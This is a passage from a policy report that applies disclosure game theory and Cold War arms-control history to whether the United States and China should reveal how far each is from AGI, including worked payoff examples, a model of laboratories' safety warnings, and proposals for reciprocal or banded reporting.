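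Some Chinese executives have been much franker. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He said that American laboratories could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while Alibaba used most of its computing power to serve customers. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, said that the gap might be widening.

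These remarks count against the idea that laggards always hide their position. Zhipu had gone public in Hong Kong that same week, but fear of putting off investors did not keep Tang quiet. Lin, in complaining about computing power, also came close to admitting that export controls were working. But an executive who wants more chips or government money has a reason to emphasise how far behind he is. Neither man spoke for the state or said how many months Chinese companies needed to reach AGI.

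Some Americans benefit when China seems close to catching up. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that America's lead over China was "not wide and is narrowing". In the same submission it asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train its models on copyrighted material. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, then said it was "nanoseconds behind America". He was arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell more chips in China, and if China had nearly caught up despite export controls, that was a good argument for lifting them.

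Having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false, and the same companies also gain from telling investors that they are far ahead. But the Air Force had a similar interest in 1960, and its forecasts of Soviet missiles were the least accurate. Because Americans are willing to describe China as close, Beijing can benefit from that impression without making a false claim itself. Washington can check these descriptions against CAISI's tests, but only for models that Chinese companies have released.

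## Which state speaks first

A leading state may hide how close it is to AGI to avoid an attack, and a lagging state may hide how far away it is to keep its leverage. But a rival can also learn from a state's silence by considering what kind of state would have disclosed. If the rival's guess would harm the state more than the truth would, the state does better to disclose.

### Why silence unravels

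Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, cannot lie about it, and can let anyone check it for free. If he says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should assume there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". The seller foresees this and states the true number. Economists use the term *unravelling* for this process, in which buyers read silence as bad news and one type of seller after another therefore chooses to disclose.

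Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can leave facts out but cannot misreport them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman does best to report everything. If the buyer instead has time for only a few facts, the salesman reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, if a company publishes five of its 50 test results and the lowest is 90%, a careful rival would assume that it scored 90% or less on the other 45, provided the tests were equally hard.

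Unravelling depends on there being a worst case that the rival can assume when a state stays silent. For the seller, it is the empty box. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) gives the general condition. Among the types that could have stayed silent, there must be one that none of the others would want to be mistaken for. Each type also needs evidence that rules out the types that would like to be mistaken for it. For a state, the worst case could be either being close to AGI or being far from it. No state wants to be mistaken for one that is three months from AGI if its rival might attack, or for one that is four years away if its rival would never attack.

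Grossman suggests a warranty when a seller cannot prove quality. Buyers cannot easily judge how well a company built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, so a confident seller promises to pay if it does. A state could similarly promise to pay a penalty if it reached AGI sooner than it had said. But the state would owe the penalty just as it became strong enough to refuse to pay.

### What stops the unravelling

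Proof usually costs something. In a model that Verrecchia published in 1983, a firm pays a fixed cost to disclose its value, for example by hiring an auditor. Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, gives a simple case in which the firm is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. If firms worth less than *d* stay silent, investors value a silent firm at d/2. With a disclosure cost of *C*, a firm worth exactly *d* does equally well either way when

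d − C = d/2,

so d = 2C. At a cost of 0.1, firms worth less than 0.2 stay silent. At 0.5 or more, they all do.

Disclosure would harm a state mostly through what the evidence revealed. Anthropic removed material from METR's assessment of its research for this reason. The precision of the evidence also matters. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) reports Verrecchia's later result that firms disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding it then hurts them more. Evidence of a state's distance from AGI is very imprecise, so a rival has less reason to penalise a state for withholding it.

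A sender may also have no evidence to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studies why managers keep back forecasts that would move their firm's share price without affecting its earnings. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains, some senders in Dye's model have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. A sender with bad news can therefore pretend to be one of them. Let *q* be the chance that a manager has no evidence, and let the firm again be worth anything between 0 and 1. The model then implies that managers hide any value below

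√q / (1 + √q).

If one manager in ten has no evidence, the others hide the worst 24% of values. That share rises to 41% if half of managers have none.

A government could convincingly offer the excuse that it doesn't know how far it is from AGI, since even METR's researchers, who had wide access to Anthropic, were unsure what they saw. A rival cannot easily tell whether the excuse is true.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine the two explanations. In their theory, each sender has a cost of disclosure that only it knows. The theory reduces to Verrecchia's model if the cost is the same for everyone, and to Dye's if it is zero for some senders and infinite for others. In general, the audience cannot tell whether a silent sender has bad news or a high cost. Bertomeu and colleagues tested the theory on managers' earnings forecasts and found many that contained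 bad news, which the standard models with a fixed cost rule out.

They also show that every sender may disclose even when disclosure is costly, contrary to the common belief that some will always stay silent. This can happen when extremely bad outcomes are common enough that the audience would draw a very grim conclusion from silence. The threat of attack could have the same effect on states.

Unlike a firm that simply wants to look valuable, a state may want to seem neither too near to AGI nor too far from it. The closest published match is a 1990 model by Wagenhofer, which Suijs describes. In the model, investors reward a firm for good news, but a competitor acts against the firm if it thinks the firm is worth more than some threshold. When disclosure is free, one stable outcome is for every firm to disclose. Under some conditions there is another, in which firms with bad or good news stay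 silent and those in the middle disclose. For example, if firms are worth between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.8, and the competitor's action costs the firm 0.6, the equations imply that firms worth less than about 0.43 or more than 0.8 stay silent in this second outcome.

This shared silence is *pooling*, in which senders with different secrets behave alike so that a rival cannot tell them apart. Firms with good news depend on the others staying silent too, because if only strong firms stayed silent, the rival would act against any silent firm.

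Suijs adds a fixed cost of disclosure to this model. Universal disclosure is then never stable, though universal silence can be. In some cases, firms pay to reveal bad news because the competitor would otherwise act against them. A lagging state that admitted its weakness to avoid an attack would be acting in much the same way.

Top-ranked organisations sometimes stay silent while mid-ranked ones disclose. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites findings that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Restaurants with the best hygiene ratings also tend not to display them, while those with slightly lower ratings do. But a famous school may keep quiet because applicants already know it is good, and unlike a state, it has no reason to fear an attack. These cases are only weak evidence about how states would behave.

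### A state with four possible distances

The following example and its numbers are invented for this report. A state is 3, 12, 24 or 48 months from AGI. It knows which, but its rival considers all four equally likely. The rival is between 3 and 48 months away, so the state leads if it is at 3 months and lags if it is at 48.

The state can prove its distance from AGI, which has no direct effect on its payoff, or stay silent. If the rival does not attack, the state gets 40 minus the distance the rival expects, because a state that seems closer to AGI has more bargaining power. If the rival attacks, the state gets −100. The rival attacks if it thinks the probability that the state is 3 months from AGI is above p*, the strike threshold above which attacking looks better than waiting.

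Suppose p* is 0.6 and the state would stay silent at any distance. The rival then expects the average distance, 21.75 months, so silence is worth 18.25 to the state. But a state at 12 months would disclose, because disclosing is worth 28. Silence then implies one of the other three distances, which average 25 months, so its value falls to 15. A state at 24 months would then disclose too, because disclosing is worth 16.

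That leaves 3 and 48 months, with an average of 25.5, so silence is now worth 14.5. The probability that the state is 3 months away has risen to one half, but it is still below 0.6, so the rival does not attack. A state at 48 months would get −8 by disclosing, and a state at 3 months would provoke an attack, so neither discloses and the unravelling stops. The table gives the payoffs for checking this outcome and an alternative.

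| Distance | Payoff from disclosing | Payoff from silence if 3 and 48 pool | Payoff from silence if the rival reads it as "3 months" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −100 | 14.5 | −100 |
| 12 months | 28 | 14.5 | −100 |
| 24 months | 16 | 14.5 | −100 |
| 48 months | −8 | 14.5 | −100 |

When the states 3 and 48 months from AGI pool by staying silent, no state can do better by changing its choice. Disclosing gives the state at 12 months a payoff of 28 and the state at 24 months a payoff of 16, both more than the 14.5 from silence. The states at 3 and 48 months get more from silence than from disclosing.

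In the alternative outcome, the rival treats silence as proof that the state is 3 months from AGI and attacks. A state at 48 months now discloses, because its payoff is −8 if it discloses and −100 if it is attacked. States at 12 and 24 months also disclose. Only a state at 3 months has no reason to disclose, since the rival would attack it either way. This outcome is also stable, because the rival interprets silence correctly.

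When p* is 0.6, the outcome depends on how the rival interprets silence. Bertomeu and colleagues choose between such outcomes by assuming that the sender can propose a reasonable interpretation of its own silence. This assumption favours the outcome in which silence is worth most, which here is pooling.

Pooling fails if p* falls to 0.4, as it would if the cost of a strike fell from 30 to 20 in the earlier calculation. States at 12 and 24 months disclose as before. If the states at 3 and 48 months both stayed silent, the probability that a silent state is at 3 months would again be one half, which is now enough for the rival to attack. The state at 48 months therefore discloses and gets −8. If the state at 24 months also stayed silent, the probability would fall to one third and the rival would not attack. But that state gets 16 by disclosing and only 15 by staying silent, so it discloses.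 The only outcome that remains is the one in which the rival takes silence to mean that a state is at 3 months.

A rival that is readier to attack makes the laggard speak first, which exposes the leader. Suppose China is 48 months from AGI and the United States is 3 months away. China proves its distance and the United States says nothing. China can infer that the United States must be at 3 months, because it would have spoken at 12, 24 or 48. When laggards were unwilling to admit their weakness, silence could also mean that a state was far behind, so it did not expose the leader. The change lowers the laggard's payoff from 14.5 to −8 and the leader's from 14.5 to −100.

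### How much depends on the payoffs

The leader can be protected if disclosing slightly lowers a state's payoff. Suppose that p* is still 0.4 but disclosing lowers the payoff by 2. A state at 24 months would now get 14 by disclosing and 15 by staying silent with the states at 3 and 48 months, so it stays silent. The rival then puts the probability of "3 months" at one in three and does not attack. If verification reduced the payoff by little enough, the state at 24 months would disclose again, leaving the leader exposed to attack.

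The result also requires the laggard to fear an attack more than it fears looking weak. Suppose an attack leaves the state with −5 instead of −100, because it is a cyberattack that causes only a short delay. A state at 48 months would rather suffer the attack than get −8 by admitting its distance, so it stays silent. The rival then attacks every silent state, although half of them are four years from AGI. The laggard would disclose only if an attack left it with less than −8. It may well think an attack bearable, because its programme has less to lose, and an attack that does little harm may also have little downside for the attacker, which lowers p*.

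The least realistic assumption is that a state can prove exactly how far it is from AGI, since strength is easier to prove than weakness. A state at 3 months can show that it is no more than 24 months away by demonstrating an older model, but a state at 48 months has no model good enough to show this. Suppose that states can prove only such upper limits, and that p* is 0.4. Then it is stable for the states at 3, 12 and 24 months to prove only "no more than 24 months", provided that the rival would take any stronger proof as a sign that the state is at 3 months. The rival's average estimate is 13 months, and it sees a one-in-three chance that the state is at 3 months, which is below p*, so it does not attack. All three states get 27. The state at 48 months cannot prove the same limit and gets −8, so in this case the laggard is exposed while the leader is safe.

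### When a safety warning reveals progress

A developer can also reveal its progress by warning others of a danger. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it set up a programme to help defenders repair them. Competitors could infer from the warning that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding begins with this case, then models a warning that contains no information about performance, to see how much a rival could learn from the warning alone.

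In the model, laboratory A knows whether it has evidence of a dangerous capability, whether its research is advanced, and what it would lose by reporting. Advanced laboratories are more likely to find dangers. If A has evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. If it publishes, defenders reduce the danger. Laboratory B then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, which Ding calls pursuit.

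A gains *b* from warning. This includes the benefit to A of a lower risk of accidents and any reward from outside. The cost of reporting, *k*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and *C*. If B speeds up, A loses K_H if it is advanced and K_L if it is not. K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose. If B speeds up after a warning with probability *x*, A warns when

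k ≤ b − K × x,

where K is K_H or K_L. An advanced laboratory therefore stays silent at some costs that a less advanced one would accept.

For B, the warning is mixed news. It confirms a danger, which makes haste riskier, but it also suggests that A has made progress, which makes catching up more valuable as long as A's lead is not insurmountable. B gains v_H from speeding up if A is advanced and v_L if it is not. It pays *c* to speed up and bears an extra risk *h* if the danger is real. After a warning, B speeds up if it thinks the probability that A is advanced is at least

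u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

In Ding's numerical example, v_H = 10, v_L = 0 and c = h = 3, so *u* is 0.6. Advanced laboratories make up 70% of those with dangerous findings. If all the laboratories with dangerous findings published warnings, B would put the probability at 0.7 and speed up every time.

But advanced laboratories would then hold back. With b = 4, K_H = 3, K_L = 1 and C = 12, certain pursuit would leave only 8% of the advanced laboratories willing to warn, compared with 25% of the others. Fewer than half of all warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and B would no longer gain by speeding up. The two sides settle where exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, so that B does equally well whether or not it speeds up. If *q* is the share of laboratories with dangerous findings that are advanced, and *q* is above *u*, the probability of pursuit is

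x = b / b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u),

up to a maximum of 1. Here b† is 6.6, so B speeds up after 61% of warnings.

If a government offered a reward for warnings, *b* would rise and more laboratories of both kinds would warn, but B would also respond to each warning more often. As long as *x* is below 1, the share of warnings from advanced laboratories would stay at 60%. An official who checked only the number and quality of the warnings would see an improvement but would not notice that the race had sped up.

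| | b = 4 | b = 7 | b = 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report a danger | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Public warnings after which B speeds up | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk (percentage points) | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

The changes in risk are small compared with the example's initial 3.6% chance of an accident. Each warning lowers the risk by three points, and B raises it by four each time it speeds up in response. Warnings therefore raise the risk overall when B speeds up after more than three quarters of them, which happens when *b* exceeds 4.95. The risk is lowest when *b* is about 2.5. If A receives no outside reward, its warnings always lower the risk, because A would warn only if the repairs outweighed the danger from a faster rival.

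If the reward is very small, every laboratory may stay silent because B would take any warning as a sign that the laboratory giving it is advanced. Ding doubts the silence would last, since less advanced laboratories have the most to gain by breaking it, and B should realise this.

The confidential channel in the table lets A report to defenders without B finding out. It reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it lowers the risk by two points instead of three. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use it, and the others still warn in public. B then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

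### What carries over to states

Ding writes about laboratories, but a leading government has the same reason to keep quiet about dangers it finds. Beijing should not assume that American companies have found nothing just because they have issued no warnings. It should also treat a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than a compulsory one. In Ding's example, a law requiring every laboratory to report would raise the share of advanced laboratories among those reporting from 60% to 70%, and B would speed up every time. A treaty that required safety warnings could therefore speed up the race, even as it helped defenders.

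The confidential channel is harder for rival states to copy. The United States could get a flaw in American software fixed without telling Beijing, but it could not warn operators in China without alerting Beijing too. To prevent an accident in China, it would have to accept that the warning might also reveal its own progress toward AGI.

States may also fear an attack, which would harm an advanced programme more than faster competition would. If K_H is 6 instead of 3, with everything else unchanged, Ding's formula gives a probability of pursuit of 27%, down from 61%. The rival responds less often because responding as often as before would deter most advanced laboratories from reporting, and it would learn little from the remaining warnings. Both kinds of laboratory therefore report slightly more often. The same reasoning might restrain a state from attacking after every warning. But the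 result assumes that the rival understands how its behaviour affects who reports, which is a lot to expect of a government in a crisis.

### Who moves first

A leader has most reason to disclose first if its programme is hard to attack. Suppose its defences cut the chance of a successful strike to one in five. With a loss *L* of 100 and a cost *c* of 30, p* is 1.5, which no probability can reach. In the four-distance example, a state at 3 months can then disclose its distance and get 37. States at 12 and 24 months disclose too, and the rival attributes any remaining silence to a state at 48 months, so the unravelling now exposes the laggard.

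Nuclear weapons could protect a leader as well as physical defences do. If Fearon is right that these weapons would still deter a state with AGI, the leader can safely speak first. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about the stakes and the ease of sabotage, the laggard is more likely to speak first.

Beijing would act on its own estimate of p*, so strong American defences would not help if Beijing thought it could get past them. Washington would need to convince Beijing that those defences work before proving that it was three months from AGI. Even a well-protected United States might prefer to stay silent if its lead were so small that disclosure would make Beijing work harder.

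A laggard has reason to disclose first if its rival might wrongly believe it is close to AGI and attack. It must also be able to prove its weakness and be willing to give up some leverage. China hardly meets these conditions in late 2026. American testers already place its public models months behind, so Washington is unlikely to think China is close to AGI unless it suspects a secret programme, which Beijing would struggle to disprove.

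A laggard that fears an accident could have another motive to disclose, because proof that it is far behind would give the leader time for caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that the leader would use that time for safety, since it would no longer feel pressed to deploy AGI before its rival.

Neither state discloses first if proving its distance from AGI would reveal too much, or if each can plausibly claim not to know that distance. A state also has little reason to disclose what its rival has already worked out. If Beijing knows that it is ten months from AGI, and public tests place it seven months behind the United States, it already has grounds to think that the United States is about three months away. American silence would then conceal little, but a statement would make Beijing more certain, which could be dangerous.

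Silence also protects a leading state less over time, because its companies release their models to make money. A leader relying on silence therefore has to reach AGI, or make itself harder to attack, before rivals can tell from its public models how close it is.

When both states are far from AGI, either can disclose first with little fear of attack. If the United States is 36 months away and China is 42, proof of either distance shows that no state is about to reach AGI. But early disclosure changes how a rival interprets later silence. If the United States reported its distance every year and stopped when it was six months from AGI, China would have good reason to suspect that the United States was close.

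## Reciprocal disclosure

The state that discloses first takes a risk that its rival does not, so the two might agree to disclose together. In a *reciprocal disclosure*, each state reveals its distance from AGI on condition that the other does too. For example, the United States and China could exchange sealed reports at the same moment, each with evidence that the other can check, so that neither reveals its position without learning the other's.

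Reciprocal disclosure would still harm each side differently. If the United States is 3 months from AGI and China is 9 months away, the United States would face a higher risk of attack and China would lose leverage. In the earlier example of a state with four possible distances, proving a distance of 3 months brought a payoff of −100 and proving 48 months brought −8. Those payoffs stay the same if the rival also proves its distance.

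In return, each side gets the other's report. This can be very valuable to a leader, because proof that its rival is far behind would give it the time for safety that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes. Beijing gets a warning that it could act on, which makes the warning valuable to Beijing and dangerous to Washington.

An offer to exchange reports also puts pressure on a side that would rather not disclose. If Beijing proposed an exchange and Washington declined, Beijing would wonder why, and one obvious explanation would be that the United States was close to AGI.

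### How much openness a deal can bear

Proof requires access, and access can help a rival as well as reassure it. Coe and Vaynman model this transparency–security trade-off with one state that might arm and another that might inspect it. In each period, the inspecting state either attacks or offers a division of whatever is in dispute. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer, and may then secretly invest in new weapons. If the investment succeeds, everyone sees the weapons, and the newly armed state can demand better terms. If it fails, the inspecting state may still detect the attempt, and is more likely to if it has monitors in the country.

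Under a deal, the state that might arm gets better terms for holding back and loses them if it is caught. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, and *t* the chance that the inspecting state detects a failed one. *S* is what the two sides save by having a deal, *G* is what the weapons would gain the cheat compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of an attempt. Leaving out the discount for delay, a deal can deter cheating if

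[a + t(1 − a)] × S ≥ a × G − k.

Suppose two states have 100 units to divide. In a war today, the inspecting state would get 65, the other would get 15, and 20 would be destroyed. New weapons would raise the other state's share in a war from 15 to 75, and each attempt to build them costs 1. If an attempt works one time in ten, the inspecting state has to detect only 17% of failed attempts. That rises to 44% if it works one time in five, and 79% if it works three times in ten. The numbers are invented, but they show why a state that could arm quickly needs closer monitoring. A programme three months from AGI might get there before the inspectors' next visit, so an exchange at that distance would need much closer monitoring than one at 36 months.

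Monitors also learn things that would be useful in a war. The inspecting state must prefer the deal to attacking with that knowledge, and the inspected state must prefer it to expelling the monitors and arming openly. If attempts to arm succeed one time in five, expelling the monitors is worth 26 units to the inspected state, so a deal can give the inspecting state at most 74. If inspections raise what the inspecting state could win in a war from 65 to 70, a deal is still possible. If they raise it to 80, that state would rather attack, and the other state, foreseeing this, keeps the monitors out. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if they can reveal enough to deter cheating without making an attack worthwhile.

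If inspections had no military value, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, a state keeps monitors out to protect its chances in a war, even though its rival already knows that it is arming. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of a hidden programme, which American officials failed to see in Iraq. The appendix also extends the model to two states that can both arm and finds the same main results.

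Between the world wars, the Allies knew that inspecting an army was possible because they had verified German disarmament with intrusive supervision. France wanted inspections in any wider deal on armies and air forces, but Britain and the United States resisted. Britain's First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and inspections might have shown the French that the promise was worth little. The United States feared what Japan would learn about American defences in the Philippines. A state lagging in AI would be in much the same position as Britain, since it would have to show its weakness to its friends as well as its rival.

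Coe and Vaynman's cases cover about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes the trade-off look common. But the trade-off is hard to separate from distrust, since a government that trusted its rival would worry less about what inspectors saw.

A disclosure agreement would be less demanding than these arms treaties in one respect, because each state would promise only to report its distance from AGI truthfully, not to stop building AI. Cheating would mean hiding a faster programme.

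### Whether anyone can inspect AI

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how two features of a technology can worsen the trade-off: how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used. They examined 24 weapon technologies and found that agreements almost never emerged where both problems were present, a combination they call the "dead zone".

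The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to include the American Space Shuttle. Only inspections could have established what such craft were for, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space.

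Nuclear power was easier to inspect, even though a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. The industry is largely separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. That gave Moscow less reason to attack. A state that lags in AI might get the same benefit from proving how far behind it is.

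Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that verifying limits on the most general AI models would probably mean disclosing algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. They instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would keep military AI recognisable by giving it separate hardware or a technical watermark. These measures would reveal little about a state's distance from AGI, because the first system to reach AGI may well be a company's general-purpose model with no military marking.

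Part of their pessimism matters less for disclosure. A state's distance from AGI depends on its most capable system, whoever uses it, so inspectors would not have to decide whether that system was military. But they would have to find it, and a data centre training it may look much like one serving customers. They would also need evidence of how fast the research was moving, and companies guard that information closely.

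In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that states cannot control AI in general but think a project to build superintelligence would be different. It would need the largest data centres, which rivals can see from outside. Until it succeeded, nothing in the economy or the armed forces would depend on it. A state could protect its other secrets by keeping the computers that train the system apart from those that run military AI.

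They also think that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. In their model, each state gets 10 if both hold back from building superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better whenever *q* is above one in nine. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *q* would have to be above one half. And if a government would rather win the race than see both sides hold back, racing is better for it whatever *q* is.

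Katzke and Futerman admit that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computing power. That warning has become more serious since 2024. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years at the slow end of that range, and fewer than 30 at the fast end. Inspectors could find a cluster of 11,000 chips but probably not one of 30. Barnett adds that a state may refuse to open its military data centres whether or not it is hiding anything there. He is more hopeful about tracking researchers, since few can advance the frontier and rivals might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project.

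States could therefore exchange information about large data centres more easily than about research. But a state's distance from AGI depends on both, and data centres have proved a weak guide to that distance.

### Open Skies and the missile treaties

At a 1955 conference in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their nuclear facilities and launch sites. According to the U.S. State Department's historians, Khrushchev refused the plan, which became known as Open Skies, and called it an espionage plot.

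Washington offered better terms in October by including American bases overseas, but Moscow did not accept, according to an official chronology in a nuclear archive run by ICAAD, a human rights group. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, had his own plan for inspectors on the ground. According to the chronology, the United Nations General Assembly voted 56 to 7 in December to give both plans priority, but Bulganin rejected aerial inspection again in February 1956.

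The terms were the same for both sides, but the Soviet Union had more to lose. Anyone could learn a great deal about the United States from its newspapers, while Soviet secrecy hid the location of important sites and the weakness of Soviet nuclear forces. Adding American bases gave Moscow more to photograph but did not reduce the value of its own secrets.

By the 1970s much of that secrecy had gone, because satellites photographed the Soviet Union without its permission. The two sides had failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but in 1972 they limited missiles in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, SALT I, which relied on satellites instead of inspectors for verification. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on how easily military missiles could be told apart from civilian space rockets. In the early 1960s both used similar launch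 pads, but the Soviet Union later moved its missiles into underground silos, which made them easy to distinguish. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better spying on AI will not be enough unless the most advanced projects also start to look different from ordinary ones.

The two governments went further in the SALT II treaty of June 1979 and agreed on how many weapons each side had. The figures below, for 1 November 1978, come from documents published by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), with the totals added up.

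| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| Launchers for missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 1,046 | 704 |

The Soviet Union had more launchers, and the United States had more bombers and more of the advanced missiles, so neither country was ahead in everything. A comparison of distances from AGI gives only one ranking, so one side must come second.

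The figures also served a purpose that both sides had already accepted. President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in 1974, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project) set the limit at 2,400 weapons, falling to 2,250 in 1981. By the 1978 count, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 weapons and the United States 34 to reach the lower limit. The treaty never came into force, but the two sides had already exchanged their figures.

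Satellites could not track medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, so the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had to cover inspections. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators asked for access to almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories.

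In the second round, the United States asked for access to only one Soviet missile factory and devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their military was mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. Inspections might embarrass the generals but would hardly affect the balance of power. The treaty also set a date for inspections to end. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so the two sides again made unequal concessions to reach the same limit.

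By the time of SALT II, Soviet secrecy was worth less than it had been in 1955, and negotiators had learned to ask for less. Public tests of AI models now reveal some of a state's capabilities, as satellites did for weapons, but they miss unreleased models and research. An exchange of distances from AGI today would therefore be closer to Open Skies than to SALT II. This time the United States might be the one to refuse, because the leader in AI has the best unreleased models and fears attack, whereas in 1955 the weaker state had more to hide.

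### Reports in bands

The sensor at the Soviet factory settled one question and revealed little else. States could similarly report their distance from AGI in bands, such as "more than six months", instead of as an exact figure. In the earlier example, distances of 3, 12, 24 and 48 months are equally likely, and a state gets 40 minus the distance its rival expects, or −100 if the rival attacks. Suppose the rival attacks when it puts the chance of "3 months" above 0.4, and a state can prove only that it is more than six months away.

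If the two sides have agreed to exchange these reports, the states at 12, 24 and 48 months from AGI all make one. The rival expects the average of the three, 28 months, so each gets 12. A state at 3 months cannot make the report, so the rival can tell from the missing report that it is at 3 months.

| Distance | Payoff with exact proof | Payoff with the band | Payoff if nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
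| 3 months | −100 | −100 | 18.25 |
| 12 months | 28 | 12 | 18.25 |
| 24 months | 16 | 12 | 18.25 |
| 48 months | −8 | 12 | 18.25 |

The band helps the laggard compared with exact proof, because the laggard no longer has to admit that it is 48 months away. It does nothing for the leader and makes the state at 12 months worse off, so that state may refuse to take part or try to prove its exact distance. If it can prove its distance, only the states at 24 and 48 months remain in the band, and each gets 4. The state at 24 months would then prove its distance too, and the laggard would get −8 again. Bands therefore work only if states cannot prove more than their band, or have agreed not to.

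The last column shows the outcome without an agreement when bands are the only possible proof. If every state is silent, the rival puts the chance of "3 months" at one in four and does not attack. No state gains by reporting, since a report yields 12 and silence yields 18.25. The agreement endangers the leader because it lets the rival infer the leader's position from its silence. A state would sign only if the other side's report was worth more to it than the loss from its own obligation to report, which is 6.25 for the states that can make the report and 118.25 for the leader.

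An agreement looks much better if the rival would attack on a one-in-four chance. Silence then leads to an attack at every distance. With the band, three of the four distances are safe, and the leader is no worse off than before.

Moving the edge of the band can protect the leader but leaves the laggard worse off. If the report is "more than 24 months", the states at 3, 12 and 24 months all stay silent. The rival sees a one-in-three chance that a silent state is at 3 months, so it does not attack, and each of the three gets 27. The state at 48 months is alone in its band and gets −8 again. The rival also learns much less about whether AGI is close, which is what it most wants to know.

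A six-month band would be easy to agree on if the United States were 36 months from AGI and China were 42. Both could report "more than six months", and neither would reveal which was ahead. If the United States were 3 months away and China 9, only China could truthfully report this, so the exchange would reveal that the United States was ahead.

### What the leader would need in return

A leader near AGI would have to be confident that its report would not lead to an attack. Suppose Washington has proved that it is three months from AGI. With the figures used earlier for the strike rule (a loss of 100, an even chance of success and a cost of 30), attacking would reduce Beijing's expected loss by 50, for a net gain of 20. Washington could outweigh that gain by giving Beijing benefits worth more than 20 that would stop if Beijing attacked.

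Those benefits might be chips, access to American models or the kind of technology-sharing bargain discussed earlier. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises that rewards tend to work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. A single reward given in advance would leave Beijing with nothing to lose by attacking. But if the exchange took place three months from AGI, most of the benefits would have to come after the United States had it, when Washington could stop them at will. At 36 months, Beijing would have more reason to count on the benefits, because years of them would come before AGI.

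Washington could add a guarantee about how it would use AGI, such as the restraint pledges described earlier. Patell and Guest warn that such a commitment might help adversaries coerce the United States. They also regard verifying claims about another country's AI systems as an unsolved technical problem, so a guarantee that depended on how American AI behaved would be hard to verify, like the disclosure it was meant to make safe.

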